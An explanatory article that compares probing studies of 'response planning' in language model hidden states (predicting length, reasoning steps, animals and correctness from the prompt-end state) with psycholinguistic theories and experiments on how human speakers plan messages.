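# Response planning in language model hidden states and message planning in human speakers

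## How language models produce a response and how researchers read their hidden states

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write their answers one small piece of text at a time. Most of their training consists of predicting the next piece from the pieces before it. Yet since 2025 researchers have used the numbers inside these models to predict features of a whole response, such as its length, before the first word appears. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) named this finding *response planning* in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. Other researchers doubt that it should be called planning. Human speakers also prepare what they are going to say, but how useful the comparison is depends on what exactly the model findings show.

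One of the prompts Dong and colleagues used was "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" After a model has processed this question, but before it has written anything, what is already settled about its answer?

### From prompt to response

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The model's layers then transform these vectors, one layer after another. The vector a layer computes at a token is called a *hidden state*. Many papers, including *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025), use "hidden state" and "activation" interchangeably. GPT-J-6B, an older open model, has 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a ten-token question produces 280 hidden states.

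At the last token, the model converts the top layer's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some procedure picks one token, the model appends it to the text, and the computation repeats for the next token. The *prompt-end state* is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before any of the response exists (there is one per layer). It is obviously related to the first token of the response, but it is less obvious whether it is related to the rest.

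Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, "Oceans" 0.3 and "Because" 0.1. *Greedy decoding*, as defined in Columbia University's language processing course *COMS 4705*, takes the most likely token at every step, so it would always pick "The". *Sampling* draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so it would pick "The" about six times in ten.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters for the question about oceans. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt always yields the same response, so in one sense the prompt settles everything about the answer, just as the thousandth digit of pi is settled before anybody works it out. The interesting question is what the model has already computed in a form that is easy to read. Under sampling, even a perfect reading of the hidden state at the end of the prompt would not reveal the exact response.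 In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) had one model answer each of a set of school mathematics problems ten times. On average, the length of an answer differed from the median length of the other nine by about 35 tokens. Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding. For sampling, they suggest averaging a property over several responses or training a predictor to output a distribution.

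Another component, *attention*, lets the computation at one token draw on hidden states at earlier tokens. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) point out in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* that this is the only way information moves between tokens inside the model. Each layer uses the previous layer's states at the current token and all earlier ones, so what the model computed at the word "oceans" is still available when it writes the fiftieth word of its answer. A plan stored in the prompt-end state could therefore, in principle, guide the whole response. But that state does not need to hold everything, so if researchers don't find something there, the model may still have computed it at another token.

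### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from hidden states, while the model itself stays fixed. To build one for response length, researchers proceed as follows:

1. Collect many prompts of one kind, for instance general questions like the one about oceans.
2. Run each prompt through the model and save the prompt-end state at every layer.
3. Let the model write its response.
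4. Label the response, here by counting its tokens.
5. Train the probe on part of the data to predict the label from the saved state.
6. Test it on prompts that it has never seen.

Dong and colleagues used 60% of their data for training and 20% for the final test. With the remaining 20% they chose the layer and the size of the probe. In symbols, the probe has to learn

h(Hₓ) → g(y)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, Hₓ is the prompt-end state at some layer, g is the rule that turns a response into a label, and h is the probe. If the answer about oceans runs to 212 tokens, g(y) is 212, and the probe does well if h(Hₓ) comes out near 212. The response appears only on the right-hand side, so the probe never sees it.

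Two kinds of leakage can make a probe's results misleading. First, the opening words of a response may reveal the label, so that the probe is only predicting the next token. Dong and colleagues, who had models continue a story with a new animal, therefore discarded responses that named the animal in the first two words. Second, related examples may appear in both the training and test data, and a probe could then score well by recognising the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes many states from the same written-out reasoning, therefore keeps all the states from one question on the same side of the split.

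A *linear probe* multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For a hidden state of two numbers, (2, −1), with weights 30 and 10 and a constant of 50, the predicted length is 60 − 10 + 50 = 100 tokens. A *one-hidden-layer probe*, which Dong and colleagues used, computes several such sums, sets the negative ones to zero and combines the results. It can capture patterns that a linear probe misses. For example, if responses are long when a prompt asks for a list or for an explanation, but not when it asks for both, no single weighted sum of those two features predicts the length correctly in every case.

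The more flexible probe's extra power makes its success in that example harder to interpret. The model may have represented "this will be long", or it may have represented two facts about the prompt, which the probe then combined. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues summarise a long-standing complaint that probe accuracy mixes what a hidden state encodes with what the probe can learn by itself. Merzouk and colleagues used only linear probes for this reason. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a linear probe can also add up facts about the prompt.

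### Scores, and what to compare them with

For categorical labels, such as which animal enters a story, researchers often report the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose a probe predicts "owl" for ten stories and is right about eight, so its precision is 0.8. If sixteen stories contain an owl, the probe has found half of them, so its recall is 0.5. Its F1 score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. With four equally common animals, random guessing scores about 0.25.

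For numbers such as length, *correlation* measures whether predictions rise and fall with the true values. If a probe predicts 10, 20 and 30 tokens for responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, its Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, is a perfect 1. If it predicted 10, 20 and 90 instead, the Pearson correlation would drop to about 0.92, but the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the ranking, would stay at 1.

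*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between prediction and truth. Merzouk and colleagues illustrate it with a four-token answer to "How old is the son?", where the true remaining token counts are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Predictions of 6, 3, 4 and 1 miss by 2, 0, 2 and 0, a mean absolute error of 1. Predictions can correlate strongly with the true values and still have a large mean absolute error. The probe that predicted 10, 20 and 30 above misses by 180 tokens on average, while always guessing 200 would miss by only 67. A high correlation therefore means that the probe can sort responses by length, but not necessarily that it can predict how long any of them will be.

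Beating a constant guess is easy, though, because the prompt itself often reveals a lot about the response. The word "briefly" predicts a short answer without any information from inside the model. A stricter comparison is the *text-only baseline*, a predictor that uses only the words of the prompt. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built one from word and character counts to check probes that detect harmful requests. On a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On prompts from other sources, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20.

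How much hidden states improve a probe's predictions also depends on what it predicts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improve predictions of answer correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best predictor without them, which is within the noise. They improve predictions of whether the model will refuse or make something up by 7.4 points over word counts. Probe results are hard to interpret without comparisons to predictors that don't use hidden states.

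The model computes its prompt-end state from the prompt, so a probe that beats the word-count baseline shows that the model has extracted information that word counts miss. That information may still be about the question rather than the answer. For example, a probe could predict a long response from a state that represents the question as hard and broad, whether or not the model represents length.

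### Decodable, used, or shaping the path

The word "planning" can cover three claims of increasing strength, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together:

- The information is *decodable*: a probe can predict a property of the response from a hidden state.
- The model *uses* the information: change it, and the response changes accordingly.
- The information *shapes the words leading up to* the planned content, so that they prepare for it.

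Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model has not necessarily planned a token just because a probe can predict it from the model's hidden states. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, yet nobody would say that the task takes planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require causal evidence of two kinds. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce it. In *backward planning*, the same representation also shapes the words before it. For example, if a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a representation of "accountant" may cause it to write "an" rather than "a". In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" at the word "Texas" may well cause the model to write "Austin" later,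 but this would be forward planning only, because "is" would have come next whatever the capital was.

By this standard, successful probing is not enough to show planning. Dong and colleagues treat it as evidence of planning, but they also list the causal role of these representations as a primary open question. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their own results. The word can be defined either way, but decodability alone does not show that the model uses the decoded information.

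To test whether a model uses the information in its hidden states, researchers change those states. *Activation patching* replaces a hidden state with one from another run to see whether the output changes to match. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied it to rhyming couplets by replacing the state at the end of the first line with the state from a line with a different rhyme. In two of the three largest models they tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, yet swapping the state there had almost no effect on the rhyme the model produced. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the hidden states during generation to see whether behaviour shifts. It is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge, a direction that can push a model towards longer answers need not be one the model uses without intervention.

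### Where the question came from

Current work on whole responses grew out of a narrower question about the next few tokens. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B reveals about tokens beyond the next one. For example, the next token after "Madison Square Garden is located in" is "New", and the state at "in" might already contain "York". They trained linear models to predict the later tokens from the state. They also transplanted the state into an unrelated text to see whether the model would produce "New York" there. The best method, a transplant into a context optimised to bring the information out, recovered the token after next about 48% of the time, against 20% for a baseline based only on which tokens tend to follow which. It worked far better where the model was confident. They tested only at places where the model had predicted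 the next token correctly, so the 48% figure probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two explanations for why a model trained to predict the next token would hold information about later ones. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes things at the current token that don't help with the current prediction but will help later. Under *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the current prediction, and this happens to be useful later as well. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models, in which training could not adjust the computation at earlier tokens to reduce errors at later ones. If pre-caching matters, these models should do clearly worse than normally trained ones.

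Models trained on an artificial task that required preparation did pre-cache, meaning they computed information that was useful only for later tokens. On ordinary text, a "myopic" version of GPT-2, a small early model, was trained without any incentive to pre-cache. It did only slightly worse than the normal version, with a prediction loss of 3.40 against 3.28 (lower is better). A version that could not use earlier tokens at all scored 5.33. At least for small models, this favours the breadcrumbs explanation, in which the information a model computes to predict the next token also helps with later ones. In tests with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), pre-caching became more important with size.

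Later work by Rofin and colleagues found a much wider gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, 3.29 for the myopic models against 2.53 for the non-myopic ones, so small models can depend on pre-caching too. They also found that in Gemma 2, a larger model from Google, the internal features that mattered most for later tokens, relative to the next one, contributed less to predicting upcoming tokens from a single state. So even if a model prepares for later tokens and an observer can read later tokens from its states, the preparation may not be what makes them readable. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much states before and after the start of the output have in common, and found that how far ahead the states carry information also varies with the task.

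Wu and colleagues introduced their question by remarking that humans think ahead while speaking. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, ask what speakers have decided before the first word and what they work out while talking.

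## Theories of how people prepare what they say

The best-known theory comes from Willem Levelt, a psycholinguist whose 1989 book *Speaking* introduced much of the field's vocabulary. Levelt's *The Architecture of Normal Spoken Language Use* describes three components of speaking: one for choosing what to say, one for putting it into words, and one for moving the speech organs. Fluent speakers produce two to three words a second, too fast to ponder each one, so Levelt thinks they attend mainly to content while the rest runs automatically.

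### From an intention to spoken words

The first stage, *conceptual preparation*, starts from a communicative intention, an idea Levelt takes from the philosopher Paul Grice. A communicative intention is one that the speaker wants the listener to recognise. For example, someone who says "It is cold in here" may want the listener to close the window. The sentence doesn't mention a window, so the listener will understand the request only by recognising why the speaker made the remark. Conceptual preparation ends in a *preverbal message*, which specifies the content but not yet the words.

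The second component, the Formulator, turns the message into language in two steps. *Grammatical encoding* finds suitable words and arranges them. For example, if the message is that a mother hands a child an ice cream, the speaker's mental entry for "give" fits, because it covers any event in which someone causes a thing to pass to a recipient. The entry also makes the mother the subject of the sentence. *Phonological encoding* then retrieves the sounds of the words and builds syllables from them. The third component, the Articulator, pronounces these syllables.

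Slips of the tongue suggest that these steps are fairly separate. In *The ability to speak* (1995), Levelt quotes a speaker who said "Seymour sliced the knife with a salami". The sentence is grammatical but absurd, so the step that arranged the words apparently did not include a check on whether they made sense. Speakers do check their speech in other ways. They can revise a message before formulating it, catch a wrong word in their inner speech, or interrupt themselves after hearing it.

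### Persuading a friend to see a film

Levelt divides conceptual preparation into *macroplanning*, which sets goals, selects information and puts it in order, and *microplanning*, which gives each piece of information a perspective and a form that the Formulator can use.

Suppose Ana wants her friend Ben to see a new thriller with her. She knows that the reviews are good, that Ben's favourite actress is in it, that it lasts nearly three hours and that it leaves the cinema on Sunday. To achieve her goal, she has to make Ben want to see the film, give him a reason to go soon and get him to agree to a day. In *Speech Production*, a short encyclopedia entry, Levelt writes that speakers select information partly by using a model of what the listener already knows. Ana would therefore mention the actress and the Sunday deadline, but not the reviews, which Ben sent her, or the running time, which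 would put him off.

Ana must also decide what to say first, because she can say only one thing at a time. Levelt calls this the *linearization* problem. People tend to describe events in the order they happened, and their homes as if walking the listener through them. An argument has no such ready-made order. Ana mentions the actress first, because the deadline matters to Ben only if he wants to see the film.

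Levelt writes the relation "X is left of Y" as LEFT(X, Y). In the same notation, Ana's plan could consist of three messages:

1. State: ACT-IN(ACTRESS, FILM)
2. State: LEAVE(FILM, CINEMA), on Sunday
3. Propose: SEE(ANA AND BEN, FILM), tomorrow

She might then say: "Your favourite actress is in that new thriller. It leaves the cinema on Sunday. Shall we go tomorrow?"

Ana makes several microplanning decisions in preparing these sentences. In the first message, she makes the actress the topic. She could have started from the film instead ("That new thriller has your favourite actress in it"), just as a speaker can describe the same event as a mother giving a child an ice cream or a child receiving one. By the second message, Ben is already thinking about the film, so Ana marks it as easily accessible, and the Formulator can use "it". Sunday is news to Ben, so she marks it as prominent, and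 it will be stressed. She must also specify tense because she is speaking English. A speaker of Chinese, which Levelt describes as tenseless, would plan to express time only where it mattered.

Finally, a message consists of *lexical concepts*, which are concepts that the speaker's language has words for. Ana may picture the actress's face, but to mention her she needs a concept such as ACTRESS, STAR or the woman's name. A preverbal message therefore depends on the speaker's language, even though it isn't yet in words.

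None of these steps sets a number of words. In Levelt's account, the length of what Ana says results from how many messages she plans and how she phrases them. An observer who could read from Ana's brain only that she was about to say three short sentences about a film would know almost nothing about her plan, even though that information was correct.

### The least understood stage

Levelt acknowledges that little of this rests on experiments. In *The ability to speak*, he writes that researchers know more about some components than others, and that "the situation is worst" for conceptual preparation. He also considers it an oversimplification to treat the choice of content as a single process that researchers could isolate from the rest of human intelligence. Ana may draw on anything she knows about films, friendship and tact when she decides what to tell Ben.

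Nobody has located a step of conceptual preparation as precisely as the later step of retrieving a word's sound. People are slower to name things with rare names than things with common names. To find out why, Levelt and a colleague used words like "wee", which is rare but sounds the same as the common word "we". Speakers accessed such words as fast as common words like "me", and much faster than equally rare ones like "vile". So the delay comes from retrieving a word's sound rather than from selecting the word.

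Message planning is hard to observe partly because experimenters usually fix the content. A person who reads aloud or repeats a memorised sentence doesn't have to decide what to say. Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus (2006), in *Watching the eyes when talking about size*, point out that even people describing simple scenes can take in everything they need for a message within a few hundred milliseconds. To observe a message forming, researchers need speakers who discover part of what they have to say after they have started preparing to speak.

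### How complete must a message be before speech starts?

Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus trace this dispute back to two German scholars, who debated it for almost 40 years. Hermann Paul (1880) held that speakers prepare ideas one by one, in the order of the words. Wilhelm Wundt (1900) held that they start with a whole thought and then break it into words.

Levelt writes that a speaker can begin a sentence long before completing the message. In his model, the first concept goes to the Formulator as soon as it is ready, while the speaker is still preparing the rest. He compares these overlapping stages to roofing tiles.

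Both views have some merit. Speakers who finish the message before they start talking don't have to think and talk at the same time, which compete for attention. But extending the message as they talk lets speakers start sooner, hold less in memory and react to the listener.

Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus found a way to time when speakers add one piece of information to a message. Suppose you have to tell a partner to click on a picture of a horse. If it is the only horse on the screen, you can say "the horse". If there is also a larger horse, you need to say "the small horse". The moment you first look at the larger horse is therefore a reasonable estimate of when size enters your message.

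In their first experiment, 18 pairs of friends took turns giving such instructions over 288 trials, with twelve pictures on each screen. Only the speaker's screen highlighted the target. Some targets were simple shapes, such as a triangle, and others were complex, such as a square with triangles inside it, for which the size word comes later in the phrase. The second experiment used 20 pairs and 983 pictures of everyday objects.

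In the second experiment, fluent speakers mentioned size in 86% of the trials in which they had looked at the other object, and in 19% of those in which they had not. The timing of the first look also went with the form of the phrase:

| Experiment | What the speaker said | Average first look at the other object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "the small triangle" | 605 ms before the phrase began |
| 1 | "the triangle, uh small one" | 88 ms after |
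| 1 | "the square with small triangles" | 34 ms before |
| 1 | "the square with triangles, uh small ones" | 901 ms after |
| 2 | "the small horse" | 887 ms before |
| 2 | "thee uh small horse" | 528 ms before |
| 2 | "the horse… small one" | 14 ms before |

The most informative result is in the third row. Speakers who said "the square with small triangles" fluently had, on average, noticed the need for "small" at about the moment they started the phrase. They apparently began the phrase before their message included size, then added it in time to say "small". In the second experiment, speakers who noticed the other horse somewhat late often stretched "the" or said "uh", which gave them time to add the adjective.

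The estimates are imperfect. In the first experiment, speakers used a size word in 27% of trials where no object of contrasting size was present, so some may have mentioned size out of habit. This rate fell to 1% in the second experiment. The researchers also did not control when speakers noticed the other object, and they concede that the hesitations may have had some other cause and given speakers more time only by accident.

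Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2014), in *Processes of incremental message planning during conversation*, tested the two positions against each other with longer phrases. In each of two experiments, 36 speakers saw a grid of 20 pictures in which two neighbouring objects flashed or shifted together, and described the event to an experimenter, for example, "the star and the small dog are flashing". Because the two objects moved together, the speaker's initial message should include both. The experiments examined what happens when the speaker notices a larger dog in the grid while saying "the star".

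This late addition should make speakers stumble if they must complete the message before they start, but they should say "the small dog" fluently if they can keep extending it. The results matched the second prediction. Speakers who first looked at the larger dog while saying "the star" were no more likely to hesitate at "the small dog" than speakers who had looked before starting (p = 0.73 in the first experiment). They did stumble when they noticed a larger *star* that late, because they were already passing the point where they needed to say "small". The second experiment replicated the pattern.

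These results show that a message can grow during speech, but only by a single adjective. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka suggest that speakers may need to plan a verb, and who does what to whom, in advance. Evidence for such planning goes back to Griffin and Bock (2000). *Linear incrementality in focus and accentuation processing during sentence production* reports that people in that study who described a scene looked at no character more than the others for the first 300 milliseconds, and then looked at the one they would mention first. This suggests that they grasped the gist of the event before choosing where to begin.

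Konopka (2025), in *Scope of Message Planning*, asked how much detail the early outline contains. In the study, 51 English speakers described 64 pictures of events, such as a tailor cutting a dress. Some pictures also showed a second dress, so speakers had to say "the long dress" or "the dress with sleeves". The dress comes last in the sentence, and speakers have no grammatical reason to think about it early.

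They thought about it early anyway. Between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, speakers looked less at the tailor if there were two dresses. They also started to speak about 156 milliseconds later, against a typical start of about two seconds. When a dress needed a long description, speakers looked *more* at the tailor the longer that description would be, as if they had estimated the work ahead and put it off. This would not be explained by a second dress simply attracting the eye. Konopka concludes that the early message includes the final character and something like a tag that more detail will be needed, while the detail itself comes later.

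So Wundt seems to be right about the outline and Paul about some of the detail. Konopka notes that speakers plan less far ahead under time pressure or mental load. But all these experiments concern single sentences or phrases about pictures, which supply the content, so they don't show whether Ana already has Sunday in mind when she begins to talk about the actress.

### What a message plan requires

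Levelt was writing about people, but the account implies four conditions that a representation would have to meet to count as a message plan in anyone or anything:

- It serves a communicative goal. Ana mentions the actress because she wants Ben to come.
- It specifies content that is not yet in words, so that the same message could lead to different sentences.
- If there are several messages, it puts them in order.
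- It controls the later stages. The Formulator works from the message, so a different message would lead to different words.

The list does not require a complete plan. If people can start with an outline and fill it in, a language model should not fail the comparison just because its hidden state at the end of the prompt lacks the details of its response.

The four conditions require different kinds of evidence. A probe that predicts the length of a response does not directly test any of them. A probe that predicts which points a response will make, and in what order, would help test the second and third, provided that it does more than predict the next few words. Testing the fourth requires interventions such as activation patching. The first is the most contested, because many philosophers doubt that a language model can have a communicative goal.

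### Can a language model intend to communicate?

The classic argument against language models being able to refer to things comes from Bender and Koller (2020). As Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) summarise it in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, a language model has had no independent causal contact with bats or briefcases, so it cannot intend to refer to them. A common reply is that people also refer to things they have never encountered. Someone who has only ever read the name "Aristotle" can still talk about Aristotle by relying on how others use the name. Perhaps a model can rely on its human sources in the same way.

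Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this reply does not go far enough. Suppose a woman sees something in the window, believes it is the flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge what she said to be false, although her listeners naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat. Her intention settles which "bat" she meant, not the most natural interpretation. Relying on other speakers would not settle it, since they use the word both ways.

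They then extend the argument to all language. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain, and in principle any string of sounds could mean anything. They argue that every meaningful use of language therefore needs intentions. Because language models lack intentions on their view, what the models write is literally meaningless, even if it is useful.

The first half of this argument has a long tradition. Even *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), whose title states the opposite conclusion, traces a line of philosophers who hold that a speaker's intention determines both what a word means and which word the speaker has uttered. The second half matters more for planning, but its support is weaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye base it partly on models being trained purely on text, but many models now also learn from images. If a model writes "A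 bat is stuck in the window", its hidden states might well distinguish the animal from the sports equipment and steer the next sentence towards wings or towards a cricket match. Anyone who denies that such a state is an intention would need to say what it lacks.

A more moderate position concerns *speech acts*, the things people do by speaking, such as asserting, promising or inviting. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites philosophers who deny that language models can perform any speech acts, and others who think models may be capable only of assertions. On the second view, a model could perhaps make the assertions in Ana's first two sentences but not the invitation in her third.

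Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes language models as models of intentional communication, but only "in a specific, narrow sense". People write texts to achieve goals, so a model can predict the next word better if it infers what kind of person, with what beliefs and aims, is likely to have written the text so far. For example, a film review that opens with praise probably comes from somebody who wants readers to see the film. Andreas argues that models represent such properties, and that these representations can influence what a model writes next in the same way that people's intentions influence what they say.

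The aims a model represents are those of a likely author. A model can represent a critic's wish to fill cinemas without wanting anything itself, much as a novelist can write a persuasive letter for a character. But in Levelt's account, an intention guides the selection of content. If a representation of an author's aim guided the selection of content in a model, it would satisfy the first condition functionally, whether or not we called it the model's own goal.

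Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026), in *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, offer a more exact way to state the difference. The opening "My boss confirmed" has many plausible continuations, including "that the meeting has been rescheduled" and "we were absolutely crazy". A standard language model assigns each continuation *a* a probability given the context *c*, written p(a | c). In their account, a speaker has already fixed a goal *g*, such as conveying that "we" had made a serious mistake, and chooses only among ways to convey it, such as "we were absolutely crazy" or "that our decision made no sense at all". The corresponding probability is p(a | c, g), which they note a standard language model does not provide.

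Real conversations fit this picture of speakers. The researchers compared what people said with alternatives generated by a language model. They predicted people's choices best by assuming that speakers favour the least surprising way to express their goal, where the surprise of a continuation a in context c is −log p(a | c). Their predictions were less accurate when they compared surprise across all plausible continuations, whatever their goal.

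The two kinds of probability are related, though. By the ordinary rules of probability,

p(a | c) = Σ p(g | c) × p(a | c, g)

where the sum runs over all possible goals. If a model thinks that the boss sentence is 70% likely to be about a scheduling matter and 30% likely to be about a mistake, it can weigh the continuations that suit each goal accordingly. This is roughly what Andreas thinks models do. But the equation holds for *any* model's probabilities, including those of a model that represents no goals and relies on word patterns alone. The text a model produces therefore cannot settle the matter. Researchers have to look inside.

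Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for the user's intention in models' hidden states. People who share a finished project sometimes want recognition and sometimes want an evaluation. In six models from four families, a linear probe could identify from these states which one the user wanted. Yet three of the six did not act on this by default, and might critique the code of somebody who only wanted to share an achievement. These results support Andreas's claim that models infer the aims behind a text, but also show that a model can represent a communicative intention without that representation guiding its response.

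Even a perfect reading of what the user wants would not reveal what the model is going to say. A listener who understands exactly why Ana brought up the film may not yet have decided how to answer. Researchers can look for information about the response itself without first agreeing on what an intention is.

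## Six properties of a response predicted from the prompt

Dong and colleagues chose six properties of a response and tested whether a probe could predict each one from the model's state at the end of the prompt. By their definition, a model exhibits response planning if the probe's predictions are non-trivial. The properties had to be global, meaning they should not be evident from the first token of the response.

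The researchers give the example of a prompt that requires a yes-or-no answer in either French or English. A probe could learn to predict "oui or non" rather than "yes or no" just by detecting the language, which the next token would reveal anyway. To prevent such shortcuts, the researchers had models write something else first, such as an explanation before the final choice.

### Tasks, models and probes

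Each property had its own instruction and two sets of prompts:

| Property | Sources of prompts | Instruction to chat models | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval (general requests) | None beyond the request itself | Correlation of 0 |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K, MATH (maths problems) | Solve step by step, "starting with 'Step 1:'" | Correlation of 0 |
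| Animal in a story | TinyStories, ROCStories (short stories) | Continue "with one sentence that introduces a new animal character" | 1 in 4 |
| Multiple-choice answer | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA (everyday reasoning) | Explain "in one short sentence", then choose | 1 in 5 |
| Correctness of an answer | MedMCQA (medicine), ARC-Challenge (school science) | Write an analysis, then choose | 1 in 2 |
| Correctness of a stance on a claim | CREAK, FEVER (factual claims) | Discuss the claim "in one short sentence", then take a stance | 1 in 2 |

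The paper calls the fifth property "answer confidence", but the label records only whether the answer was right. In one example, a model had to choose what damage to the median nerve produces. It wrote an analysis and picked "winging of scapula". The correct option was "ape thumb", so the response counts as incorrect, however confident the model was.

Dong and colleagues used four pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. Each pair has a base model, trained only to continue text, and a chat model, trained further to follow instructions. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them a few worked examples instead.

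The researchers discarded responses longer than 1,000 tokens and solutions with more than eight steps. For the stories, they kept only the four animals that each model mentioned most often. They balanced the categories so that a probe could not score well by always guessing the most common one.

Each probe had one hidden layer of 1 to 1,024 units. The researchers tried eleven probe sizes at every layer of the language model, which gives 352 combinations for a model with 32 layers. They picked the best combination for each task and averaged its test scores over three training runs, using the 60:20:20 split of the data.

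The paper's definition concerns the state at the end of the prompt, but its data also include states from partway through responses, taken several tokens before the revealing word or before the end. All the states from one response are on the same side of the split, so answers don't leak from training to test. But in the test states taken mid-response, the text written so far can help the probe. For reasoning steps, for example, the label is the number of steps remaining, and a half-finished solution helps predict that number. The main scores combine the two kinds of state, so they may overstate how much a probe can read before the first word.

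### How well the probes did

The table shows the paper's exact Spearman correlations for length and reasoning steps. These measure how well the probe ranks responses. "New" means the researchers tested the probe on a different dataset from the one they trained it on. They trained it on UltraChat and tested it on AlpacaEval for length, and used GSM8K for training and MATH for testing for steps.

| Property | Model | Chat, same dataset | Chat, new dataset | Base, same dataset | Base, new dataset |
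|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Length | Qwen2-7B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Length | Llama-2-7B | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Length | Llama-3-8B | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Steps | Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Steps | Qwen2-7B | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Steps | Llama-2-7B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Steps | Llama-3-8B | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

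When probes for chat models are tested on the dataset they were trained on, the Pearson correlations for length are 0.81 to 0.85. Squaring these shows that a linear fit to the predictions accounts for roughly 65% to 72% of the variation in length. On a new dataset, the correlations fall to between 0.47 and 0.58, or about 22% to 34% of the variation. Some probes that transfer can rank responses but don't predict their values well. For the number of reasoning steps in the Llama-2 chat model's responses on MATH, the Spearman correlation is 0.47 but the Pearson correlation is only 0.12.

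Dong and colleagues conclude that models develop plans for content during their original training, while plans for structure need reinforcement from the later training that turns a base model into a chat model. This fits the results for length but not, very well, those for reasoning steps. The base version of Qwen2 scored slightly higher on reasoning steps than the chat version, and on the new dataset no base model did worse than its chat counterpart. The length comparison is also confounded because base models saw different prompts. Their answers may vary in length for reasons that have little to do with the question, in which case any probe would do worse.

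The paper presents F1 scores for the other four properties as bars without printed values. Both base and chat models scored above random guessing on all four, including on the new datasets.

The best layers for the probes depended on the property. Length and number of steps were easiest to predict from the middle layers, and the animal and the multiple-choice answer from later ones. Correctness was about equally predictable from all layers except the first few. Small probes were enough, as scores stopped improving at about 8 hidden units for correctness, 16 for length and number of steps, and 32 for the animal and the multiple-choice answer.

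The researchers also tested chat models of up to 72 billion parameters on length and animals. They left out correctness because the large models got most questions right, leaving too few errors to balance the data. Within each of four model families, probes did better on larger models, but probes on a larger model from one family did not necessarily beat those on a smaller model from another. The researchers describe this as planning ability growing with model size. However, larger models usually have longer hidden states, which give a probe more numbers to predict from, and they presumably also understand the prompt better.

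### While the model writes, and when it has to predict itself

Dong and colleagues also applied their probes for animals and correctness at evenly spaced points in the response. Accuracy was high at the start, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that a model first outlines the response, then concentrates on the next few words, and that near the end the text already written makes the outcome clear.

 

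The dip may also come from the training data. The researchers trained the probes on states from the start of responses and from a few tokens before the revealing word. If few examples came from the middle, the probes would do worst there whatever the model was doing.

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem, using its hidden states at each successive tenth of the written solution. For Llama-3.1-8B on competition problems, accuracy was 76.4% before the first token, 76.5% halfway through and 75.9% at the end. On a set of algebra questions, accuracy fell from 60% to 51.5% a tenth of the way in, but was back at 60% by the next measurement. Because the tasks differ from the earlier ones, these results don't refute the three phases, but they don't support a general drop in accuracy in the middle of a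 response.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether models could predict their own responses. In a separate run, they told chat models to estimate the length of their answer in tokens and then give the answer. Base models saw examples with lengths already filled in. The researchers compared each estimate with the length of the response from the original run. Base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths. Chat models did slightly better, but still far worse than the probes. The results for animals were similar. The researchers conclude that models encode more about their plans than they can explicitly access.

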